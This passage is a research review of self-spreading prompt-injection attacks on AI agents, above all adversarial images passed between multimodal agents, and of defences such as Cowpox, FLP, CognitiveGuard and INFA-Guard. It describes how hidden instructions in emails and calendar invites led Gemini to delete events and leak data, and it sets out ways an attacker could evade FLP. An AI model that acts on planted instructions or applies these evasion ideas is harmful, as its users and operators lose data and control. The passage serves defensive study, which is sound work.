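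The authors tested RTW-A only on Framework A. They report that it blocked all of their attacks without disrupting legitimate work, but they don't give the number of trials, the rate of mistaken refusals or any measure of delay. Mistaken refusals could be common, because the second rule restricts sending a message after reading untrusted content, which an email assistant does whenever it answers a stranger. If users had to approve every reply, they might soon approve them without reading.

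The study did not test images, but the rules don't depend on what a file contains. In Gu and colleagues' exchange, any image received from another agent would count as untrusted. RTW-A would stop an agent from loading and forwarding such images, including harmless ones.

### The worm scenario for Google's Gemini

OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, but many people use assistants hosted by large companies. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three such assistants: Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. They hid instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents sent to their own accounts. When the user asked about meetings or messages, the assistant read the hidden instructions and later acted on them.

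The researchers made the assistant delete calendar events, open a window through a smart-home system, and start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. In the tests closest to a worm, the assistant sent private information to an outside server by opening a web address that contained the information.

The paper lists a computer worm among its 14 demonstrated attacks, but its section on the worm describes only what attackers could build from the data theft.

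| Step in the worm scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant reads a hostile email | Demonstrated |
| It sends the subject of another email to an outside server | Demonstrated |
| The hostile text makes it extract the user's contacts | Projected |
| The attacker's system emails the same text to those contacts | Projected |
| Their assistants repeat the process | Projected |

Even if every step worked, the text would make the assistant hand over addresses, but the attacker's server would apparently send the next emails. Shutting down that server would stop the spread, whereas a self-propagating item needs no such server because agents forward it themselves.

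Nassi and colleagues still rated the worm "very likely" and its risk "critical". The likelihood rating reflects how easy it is to send someone a hostile email, and does not include a measured chance that one victim's assistant would infect another's.

#### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare and deploy fixes. It then introduced more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect hostile instructions. Google said it had tested these changes internally by rerunning the original attacks and many variations of them.

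The link handling and confirmations address the demonstrated data theft, which the worm scenario depends on. However, Google's account is the only evidence that the fixes worked. The researchers lowered their rating of the worm from critical to medium, but they based this on an estimate of how much harder their proposed defences would make an attack, and did not repeat the attacks.

In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical". That is a fair description of the worm itself, but it understates the parts that the researchers demonstrated on working products.

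### Images on realistic agents

None of the spreading attacks on OpenClaw, Hermes or the three anonymous frameworks used an image. Aichberger and colleagues came closest, using an image to attack agents that read screenshots, but they argued that the image could spread and did not demonstrate this.

Hostile instructions in an image could in principle spread by the methods that worked for text. An agent that read them could write them into its rules, and they would then spread as text. Only the first hop would use an image, as in Liang and colleagues' relay. The tests on released software don't show how often any of the programs would save an image file, load it again later and send it on.

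### The record of incidents

Reviews of AI security often list laboratory attacks alongside real ones. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 36 "incidents and studies" from February 2023 to January 2026. It divided each attack into up to seven stages, such as getting hostile text to the model, surviving between sessions, and moving to other systems.

In eleven of the 36 entries, the attack moves to another agent, application or system. Most of these attacks move once, for example when a compromised assistant starts another app on the same phone. Only four involve self-copying content.

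| Entry | Date | System | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | March 2024 | Email assistants | Copies itself into outgoing emails |
| Prompt Infection | October 2024 | Teams of agents | Passes from agent to agent |
| AgentHopper | December 2025 | AI coding assistants | Travels through shared code repositories |
| ZombieAgent | January 2026 | ChatGPT | Copies itself after arriving in an email or file |

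Brodt and colleagues do not report that any of the four spread among real users. Their table lists "exponential spread" as the outcome for AgentHopper, but they call it a demonstration in the text.

No entry in the list combines an image with self-copying, and only one begins with an image. In that demonstration, from October 2023, text hidden in a picture changed GPT-4V's reply, but nothing was copied to another system. The list also classes ArtPrompt as multimodal, but that attack draws its pictures with keyboard characters, so the model receives text.

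In November 2024, an attacker extracted $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. Brodt and colleagues identify it as the first real-world financial loss from this kind of attack. The attacker messaged the agent directly, and the attack did not spread.

The list is a selection of prominent cases, so its proportions don't measure how common each kind of attack is. It also ends before *AgentWorm* and the cross-platform study appeared, and leaves out Gu and colleagues' simulated image outbreak.

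Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and graded it by where it came from. Level A covers attacks that researchers build for a controlled test, level B covers security problems observed in unmodified released software, and level C covers confirmed incidents outside the laboratory. *AgentWorm*'s result on unmodified OpenClaw fits level B, and reaching level C would require an outbreak among real users.

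Matsuoka reports real incidents involving parts of such attacks, including self-spreading software packages and agents that crossed the boundaries set for them. He found no public case of the complete scenario he studied, in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many agents until a trigger makes them cause damage together. A self-propagating image would not have to lie dormant or destroy anything, so this finding is only indirectly relevant.

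In June 2026, Guan and colleagues described a different kind of threat, a worm in which an AI agent itself found and exploited software vulnerabilities on an isolated network of 33 machines.

These reviews therefore contain no confirmed case of a self-propagating image outside a test. They are weak evidence that none has occurred, because neither was a dedicated search of news reports and security advisories for such images, and neither covers events after 5 August 2026. An image that spread without changing what agents wrote or did could also go unreported.

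## Defences tested against spreading images

Two research groups have tested defences against the outbreak that Gu and colleagues simulated, using the same exchange between questioners and answerers. Gu and colleagues had called for provable defences, which in their model must keep β at or below 2γ. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues lower β by releasing a harmless image that agents retrieve instead of the harmful one. Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), published by Ma and colleagues in May 2026, raises γ by having every agent look for the harmful image in its own album and delete it.

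### Spreading a cure from a few agents

Cowpox is meant for an operator who controls only a few agents in a large population. The operator knows the albums, models and retriever of those agents but can't change any other agents. Cowpox works in five steps.

1. A defended agent receives an image and a question, and answers as usual.
2. A language model reads the answer and judges whether it is harmful. The wording of this request varies at random, which makes the check harder to fool.
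3. If the answer looks harmful, the defended agent builds a "cure", a harmless image that the retriever ranks above the harmful one.
4. The cure replaces the harmful image in the defended agent's album.
5. The defended agent retrieves the cure when it next asks a question and sends it to its partner, which stores it and passes it on.

The cure has to win when an agent's chat history already contains the harmful text. The defended agent therefore uses a plan written from such a history. If p′ is the embedding of that plan and E the image encoder, the simplest method starts from the harmful image x and looks for a pixel change φ:

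$$\max_{\varphi}\ \cos\bigl(E(x+\varphi),\,p'\bigr)$$

This raises the retrieval score without directly targeting the harmful output. Wu and colleagues also formulated a version that pushes the model away from the harmful text, but found that the simpler one was usually sufficient after enough steps, probably because the harmful output depends on precise pixel values, which further changes disturb. In a test on 200 images, the agents' answers about the cure closely matched their answers about the original picture, with BLEU scores between 0.82 and 0.87. Answers about the harmful image scored 0.01 or less.

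A second method starts from a clean image that the defended agent has seen before. It raises the image's score while keeping the image close to its caption, and stops once the image outscores the harmful image. This is useful when the attacker's image is noise with no original picture to recover.

#### The check on outputs

In a test that mixed harmful sentences with ordinary chat, the check classified 84.7% of outputs correctly. The reported false positive rate was 2.8% and the false negative rate was 12.5%. These three figures add up to 100%, so the two error rates must be shares of all outputs tested. If half of the outputs were harmful, the check missed a quarter of the harmful ones. Judging three turns instead of one reduced false negatives to 3.0% of all outputs but raised false positives to 7.9%.

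Wu and colleagues argue that misses matter little because a defended agent meets the harmful image repeatedly. This is reasonable if each check is an independent chance to catch the image. But one image tends to produce the same text every time, so text that passes the check once may well pass it again.

A more basic limitation is that Cowpox does not act until a defended agent produces harmful output. It would respond late, or never, to an image that spreads while few of the agents carrying it produce the target text, as in some of Gu and colleagues' runs.

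False alarms also do harm, since each one releases an image built to be retrieved. Four defended agents together give about two answers per round, so a 64-round run would produce at least three or four false alarms. The harm seems small, because when there was no attack, GPT-4o scored the agents' answers to a set of test questions nearly the same with Cowpox as without it.

### The three-state model

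With a cure in circulation, an agent can be clean, infected or cured. Wu and colleagues give each kind of meeting its own probability.

| Questioner | Answerer before | Answerer after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Clean | Infected | β |
| Cured | Clean | Cured | δ |
| Cured | Infected | Cured | ε |
| Infected | Cured | Infected | η |

Let x be the infected share and y the cured share, which leaves 1 − x − y clean. If agents never lose an image on their own, the shares change each round as follows:

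$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\beta x_t(1-x_t-y_t)-(\varepsilon-\eta)\,x_t y_t\bigr]$$

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\delta y_t(1-x_t-y_t)+(\varepsilon-\eta)\,x_t y_t\bigr]$$

The condition for recovery is ε > η, meaning that cured agents convert infected ones more readily than the reverse. If ε > η and δ is above zero, neither term that changes y is negative, and at least one is positive until every agent is cured. The cured share therefore keeps rising towards 100%, provided at least one agent has the cure at the start.

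The model also gives an idea of how fast the cure spreads. If the cure always wins (β, δ and ε are 1 and η is 0), the cured share grows exactly as an undefended outbreak would, and a cure that starts with one agent among 128 reaches 90% of them after 16 rounds. But the harmful image starts spreading first. If it reaches agents in random order, the first of four defended agents is on average about the 26th of the 128 to receive it.

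#### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof assumes that agents never lose images, but in the simulation they lose them as their albums fill up. These losses matter because the cure may spread less well among clean agents, whose plans differ from the ones it was built for. With a loss rate of 0.05 for both images (about right for ten-image albums), β = 0.9, δ = 0.2, ε = 0.6 and η = 0.4, the condition ε > η holds, but the cure alone would settle at only half of the population. If a few agents then carried the harmful image, their number could grow by about 12% per round. When agents lose images, the cure must also spread well enough among clean agents to stay in their albums.

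Wu and colleagues also treat ε > η as equivalent to the cure having a higher average retrieval score than the harmful image. But the retriever compares scores separately for each plan, so one condition can hold without the other. For example, a cure that scores 0.50 for every plan has a higher average than a harmful image that scores 0.51 for nine plans in ten and 0.30 for the tenth, but the retriever would still choose the harmful image nine times out of ten.

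### Results with four defended agents

The main experiment had 128 agents running LLaVA-1.5, four of which used Cowpox. The table shows results for cures built from the harmful image. Cures built with the other method did about as well.

| Change to the harmful image | Peak infection with Cowpox | Infected at round 50, Cowpox | Infected at round 50, undefended | Ever infected by round 32, Cowpox |
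|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border of 6 pixels | 74.2% | 3.1% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Border of 8 pixels | 75.8% | 1.6% | 98.8% | 91.4% |
| Colours, up to 8 | 55.5% | 3.1% | 96.9% | 83.6% |
| Colours, up to 16 | 68.8% | 2.3% | 93.8% | 89.8% |

Cowpox cleared up the outbreak only after most agents had produced the attacker's output. With the six-pixel border, four of the 128 agents were infected at round 50, but about 90% had been infected at some point. That delay may be acceptable if the output is an insult that agents exchange with each other, but it would be far too long if each infected agent deleted a file or sent out private data.

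Some of the published figures can't be right. For the undefended six-pixel attack, the paper reports that 60.9% of agents were infected in round 16 but that only 43.8% had been infected at any time up to that round. The difference between the defended and undefended populations at round 50 is much too large for such an error to explain.

A simulated agent, Mary, received the harmful image in round 3 and passed it on in round 4. She received a cure in round 25 and sent that instead in round 26. She had stopped spreading the harmful image but was still a carrier, because it remained in her album, ranked just below the cure. If the cure had left her album first, she could have started spreading the harmful image again.

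Increasing the number of defended agents from four to 16 lowered peak infection to around 40%, because defended agents encountered the harmful image earlier. With four defended agents, infection peaked later and at a higher level when the population grew from 128 to 512. Starting with more infected agents, up to 16, made the outbreak happen earlier but hardly changed its peak.

Album size had mixed effects. Wu and colleagues explain that agents with small albums soon discard the harmful image, but they also discard the cure and can be infected again. Longer chat histories made Cowpox more effective. The harmful text stayed in them longer, so the agents kept retrieving the cure and passing it on.

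In a population that mixed two answering models and two retrieval encoders, the harmful image spread less well, while the Cowpox defence worked almost as well as before. An attacker has to control both the retriever and the answering model, but a cure only has to be retrieved ahead of the harmful image.

### Whether the attacker can outrank the cure

Wu and colleagues also tested Cowpox against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker had an agent in the population and so received a copy of the cure. The attacker used that copy as the starting point for a new harmful image, optimised it to outrank the cure, and released it in round 65. The new image caused a second outbreak with a much lower peak than the first.

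The new image did worse because the same pixels had to both beat a cure that already scored highly and produce the harmful text. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one release of one image. An attacker could release another image after every cure, or choose a harmful output that the check accepts, but the test included neither case.

By the same reasoning, Wu and colleagues conclude that a cure exists for every harmful image. The defender can use any image, while the attacker is limited to images that produce the harmful text, so the defender's highest possible retrieval score is at least as high as the attacker's.

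An image that scores at least as high as the harmful image always exists, since the harmful image itself qualifies. But a cure must also be harmless, and this doesn't show that the highest-scoring image is. This gap mattered little in the experiments, because raising the retrieval score usually also removed the harmful output.

Time is a bigger problem, because the argument concerns the best possible image, while both sides use the best image they have found. Suppose the best harmless image would score 0.40 and the best harmful one 0.38. An attacker who spends a week searching might reach 0.37, while a defended agent that has to respond within a round or two might reach only 0.36, and its cure would lose. But the defender can start from the attacker's own image, needs only a slightly higher score, and doesn't have to keep its changes within a pixel limit that hides them.

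### How FLP recognises an infected agent

FLP has an agent hold practice conversations with itself before it exchanges anything with a real partner, using images from its real album rather than introducing a new one. The agent plays several made-up personas, each with a name, gender and personality. In each pair, one persona writes a plan, retrieves an image from the album and asks a question, and the other answers.

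Different personas should want different pictures. If they all end up with the same one, the album probably contains an image built to win every search. FLP measures this with retrieval entropy. If P(I) is the share of practice retrievals that returned image I, the entropy is:

$$E_{\text{ret}}=-\sum_{I}P(I)\,\ln P(I)$$

The example below uses eight personas, and therefore four retrievals.

| Images retrieved | Retrieval entropy |
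|---|---|
| Dog, street, soup, lamp | 1.39 |
| Dog, dog, street, soup | 1.04 |
| Harmful image three times, soup | 0.56 |
| Harmful image four times | 0.00 |

FLP also measures how much the text of the practice conversations varies, as one minus the average similarity between pairs of their embeddings. It counts an agent as infected only if both this value and the agent's retrieval entropy fall below thresholds taken from clean populations.

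The second measure is needed because the standard setting uses only four personas, which gives two retrievals under the published formula. These either match or differ, and in a clean album of ten images, two independent retrievals match at least 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues found that retrieval entropy alone wrongly flagged 12.3% of clean agents, close to the rate expected by chance. Requiring both measures to flag an agent reduced this to 6.8%.

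Requiring both signs also means that FLP may miss a carrier that retrieves the harmful image every time but still writes varied, normal text. Using retrieval entropy alone would catch such carriers but cause more false alarms.

### Removing the image

Once FLP has flagged an agent, it estimates how long the agent has had the harmful image by comparing the latest practice conversations with those from the previous round. An abrupt change suggests that the image has just arrived. FLP then deletes the newest image and the newest chat record.

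If the conversations have hardly changed, the image could be anywhere in the album. FLP splits the album in half, repeats the practice conversations with each half, and keeps splitting any half that still looks infected. When a suspicious group has three images or fewer, FLP deletes all of them.

FLP splits an album of ten images into two halves of five, then into groups of two and three. Removing one harmful image therefore also removes one or two clean ones. This is consistent with a test on 1,000 agents, most of which had one or two harmful images. FLP removed 97.7% of the harmful images and kept 80.6% of the clean ones, while deleting the newer half of each album removed only 51.7% of the harmful images.

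### Infection, false alarms and cost

Ma and colleagues tested FLP against eight versions of the attack, using 128 agents over 64 rounds. Four agents (3.1%) carried the harmful image at the start. The version with the six-pixel border spread furthest, with seven agents (5.47%) infected at some point. In most versions, no agents were ever infected.

The zeros are weaker evidence for FLP than they appear. FLP ran on all 128 agents, including the four where the attacker had planted the image, and often deleted it before the first exchange, so it had no chance to spread. An attacker who controls an agent could switch FLP off there or put the image back after every deletion.

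*EvolvAttack* (2026) studies a different setting, in which the agents' model itself has a hidden backdoor. A one-off clean-up in round 13 removed every hostile entry from memory but left their source, the model, in place. The model then produced new entries, and the attack later recovered to a 100% success rate.

FLP should still prevent a large outbreak if the other agents run it. If each check independently misses one carrier in ten, a new carrier would pass the image to only about 0.06 others on average before FLP caught it, far below the one needed for growth. Partial coverage would protect much less, because an undefended carrier with a ten-image album can pass on a reliable hub about nine times. Roughly 89% of agents would have to run FLP to stop the growth.

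#### False alarms when infection is rare

In a separate test on 800 agents, FLP detected 88% to 100% of carriers, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.05% of clean agents. According to the paper, 70% of the agents in this test carried the image, but its figures fit a population in which 30% did. For the six-pixel border, for instance, 86% of alarms were correct, but the reported rates would give about 97% if 70% of the agents were carriers.

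False alarms outnumber correct ones when infection is rare. At the same rates, a population with four carriers among 128 agents would produce about four correct alarms and eight false ones. With no attack, eight or nine agents would raise a false alarm in every round. After a false alarm, the halving procedure may find nothing to delete, but a rollback always removes the newest image and chat record.

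#### Computing cost

More personas made FLP more accurate but slower.

| Personas | Carriers found | Clean agents flagged | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 26.4% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 5.5% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 5.5% | 4.0 |

With one or two personas, FLP flagged carriers no more often than clean agents. Ma and colleagues chose four as a compromise and reported an overhead of 2.0 times, measured against one persona rather than an undefended agent.

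The true overhead is probably larger. A real exchange takes three model calls (for the plan, the question and the answer), or one and a half per agent. Two practice exchanges add six calls per agent in each round, so FLP would multiply the number of calls by about five, not counting any splitting of albums. Ma and colleagues suggest running the practice conversations while a device is idle, which would hide the delay but not reduce the energy use or the bill for a commercial model. Under Cowpox, only the few defended agents do extra work.

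#### An attacker who knows about FLP

FLP has not been tested against an attacker who tries to evade it. Ma and colleagues argue that evasion is inherently hard, because an image can spread only if agents behave repetitively, and FLP detects repetition. Their argument has some merit, but they underestimate an attacker's options.

An attacker could use a weaker hub, such as an image that wins only a quarter of searches. That rate is still well above the outbreak threshold for undefended ten-image albums, but two practice retrievals would both return the image only about 6% of the time. If FLP caught carriers only in those cases, each carrier would pass the image to roughly one other agent, which is close to the threshold. More personas would favour the defender.

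The easier option for an attacker is to vary the text. The attack in these tests makes every agent repeat one fixed sentence, which is very easy to recognise. An image that made agents include a false claim in otherwise normal replies might never trigger the check on textual variety, and FLP does not act without that second sign.

### Why the two papers rate Cowpox differently

Wu and colleagues report that Cowpox cures over 95% of infected agents, while Ma and colleagues report that Cowpox often lets nearly the whole population become infected. Both can be true of the same run, because the first result refers to agents still infected late in the run and the second to all agents that have ever been infected, a number that cannot fall.

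The rerun by Ma and colleagues supports this reading. With LLaVA-1.5 and colour changes of up to 16, Cowpox limited the infection rate to a peak of 40.6% and reduced it to 7.0% by round 24, but 94.5% of agents were infected at some point. For the same kind of change, Wu and colleagues reported a higher peak and a similar share of agents ever infected.

The choice of rounds also makes Cowpox look less effective. Ma and colleagues' table lists current infection at rounds 8, 16 and 24. In the original experiments, infection was still above 50% at round 32 and fell below 10% only between rounds 35 and 40. The table therefore leaves out most of the recovery, although a graph in the FLP paper shows infection under Cowpox falling to zero later.

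An outbreak that starts with four carriers instead of one runs three or four rounds ahead. The extra carriers probably make little other difference, since Wu and colleagues found that the number of initial carriers barely affected the peak.

The largest difference is how many agents ran the defence. Cowpox ran on four of the 128 agents, and FLP ran on all of them. Nobody has tested FLP on only four agents, where it could do little for the other 124, or Cowpox on all 128, where the first agent to produce harmful output would build a cure at once. The comparison therefore reflects coverage more than which method is better. An operator who runs the whole population can choose FLP, but someone who controls a handful of agents in an open network can't.

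### Newer models and repeated figures

Ma and colleagues reran the attack on three other open models, with colour changes of up to 16. In the table, an agent counts as infected if it produced the attacker's output.

| Model | Peak, undefended | Peak, Cowpox | Round 24, Cowpox | Ever infected, Cowpox | Ever infected, FLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 40.6% | 7.0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| InternVL2 | 92.2% | 74.2% | 53.1% | 100% | 0% |
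| InstructBLIP | 92.2% | 74.2% | 53.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90.6% | 82.8% | 67.1% | 100% | 0% |

Without defences, the attack reached every agent on all four models by round 24, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to LLaVA-1.5. But InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL date from 2024 and are far behind the models in current products.

The rows for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are also identical, as are all the paper's other infection figures for the two models. Two different models are unlikely to produce exactly the same figures, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The Qwen2-VL row is therefore the clearest evidence on a newer model. The diversity results contain a similar duplication, with identical figures for 6-pixel and 12-pixel borders throughout.

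### Uniform conversations

The main objection to Cowpox is that it replaces one image that every agent retrieves with another. If every agent keeps choosing the cure, they all discuss the same picture. Ma and colleagues derive this from their own version of the three-state model, in which the retrieval entropy of the whole population approaches that of the cured agents as the cured share approaches 100%. They assume that the cured agents' entropy is near zero.

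Wu and colleagues had already acknowledged that their defended agents tended to choose only one or two cures, and warned that conversations might become monotonous as these spread. They suggested temporarily switching off retrieval and making defended agents send out cures based on different pictures, but did not test this. They also acknowledged that a cure can't restore everything agents lost during the outbreak.

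In theory, the loss of variety should be temporary. The cure is designed to be retrieved when the chat history contains the harmful text, so its advantage should fade as that text disappears. The rerun suggests that variety doesn't recover quickly. Ma and colleagues measured a population's cumulative retrieval entropy as a percentage of that in a population that was never attacked. In the LLaVA-1.5 run with colour changes of up to 16, this was 52.7% at round 32 and 42.1% at round 64. If the clean population's entropy stayed constant, the attacked population had only about 31% of normal entropy in the second half of the run. Few agents were still infected by then, so the cure is probably the cause.

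The agents' conversations stayed more varied than their choice of images. In the main tests, populations with Cowpox averaged between 0.47 and 0.58 on a measure of how much the chats in one round differ from each other, compared with 0.51 for the clean population. Agents with different personalities can evidently say different things about the same picture. However, the chats moved further from the clean population's usual subjects than they did under FLP.

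FLP preserved diversity almost completely on LLaVA-1.5. Its score was exactly 100.00% at every reported round, which suggests that the researchers capped the measure at that value. On InternVL2, FLP kept only 54.4% of retrieval entropy by round 64, though no agent was ever infected. The paper doesn't explain this loss. Repeated false alarms are one possible cause, since each can delete clean images and leave an agent with fewer to choose from.

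How much this matters depends on what the agents are for. Simulated villagers who chat about pictures lose some variety. A team of agents that needs a particular chart from its store would get the wrong image, so a cure that always ranks first in retrieval could be nearly as disruptive to it as the attack.

### Cleaning images before storage

Other defences from 2026 deal with parts of the problem, though none was tested on images that spread between agents. *Visual Inception* describes one, CognitiveGuard, for a shopping assistant that stores users' pictures in memory. CognitiveGuard first adds noise to each uploaded image and reconstructs it with a diffusion model, which tends to remove fine adversarial changes. When the assistant later retrieves a memory, CognitiveGuard compares the assistant's plan with the one it would make without that memory. A large difference marks the memory as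 suspicious, and a language model also judges whether the memory is relevant.

| Defence | Attack success | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | – |
| Tracking where memories came from | 79.8% | 0.08 s |
| Cleaning images only | 45.2% | None (0.3 s per upload) |
| CognitiveGuard, faster version | 12.1% | 1.5 s |
| CognitiveGuard, full version | 8.3% | 6.5 s, or 1.8 s in parallel |

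Tracking the origin of memories barely helped, because the attacker had uploaded the image by the normal route. Attackers who optimised their images to evade the plan comparison succeeded 18.4% of the time. That is more than twice the standard attack's success rate against the same defence, but still far below the rate with no defence.

The comparison would need changes to work in Gu and colleagues' exchange, because the agents there discuss the retrieved picture and removing any picture, harmful or not, changes what they say. Cleaning every image before storage would fit more easily and would work on carriers that behave normally. It is unclear whether this would lower retrieval enough, since even a weak hub may spread between agents with small albums.

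Cleaning an image can also damage useful detail. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) cites a finding that DiffPure, a widely used cleaning method, lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at reading text in pictures from 37.1% to 20.9%. It also notes that nearly all evaluations of small pixel changes against web-page agents used attacks not optimised against the defence being tested. Gu and colleagues' image survived random resizing and compression once they had prepared it to withstand both, so stopping an unprepared attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

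Neither Cowpox nor FLP was compared with a correction for hubs, though QB-Norm stopped general hubs from ranking first in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Treating infected agents separately from attackers

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about secondary spread in text agents. In *INFA-Guard*, they point out that most safeguards classify agents as either attackers or harmless. An agent misled by an attacker fits neither group and can keep misleading others after the safeguard has cut off the attacker. When they dealt only with the attackers, the attack's success rate after three rounds was 11 points higher for poisoned memories and 30 points higher for hostile tools than when they also treated the misled agents.

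INFA-Guard uses a neural network to identify attackers and infected agents from the agents' messages and the pattern of connections between them. An infected agent should have an attacker or another infected agent among its contacts, so the network is trained to be less likely to label an agent as infected if it has no such contact. The system replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of a harmless agent. It keeps infected agents but has a language model remove the harmful content from their replies.

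| Model and attack | Success after three rounds, undefended | With INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, hostile tools | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, poisoned memory | 44.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, hostile tools | 14.3% | 3.7% |

Repairing a reply would stop self-copying text from spreading through that reply, but not an image that the software attaches automatically. The image would also stay in the album, so the agent's reply would need repairing each time it retrieved the image. *MIND* (2026) instead filters the memories that an agent has retrieved before its model reads them. In Gu and colleagues' exchange, a filter at that point could stop both the harmful reply and the forwarding of the image, if it recognised the image and the software sent only what had passed the filter.
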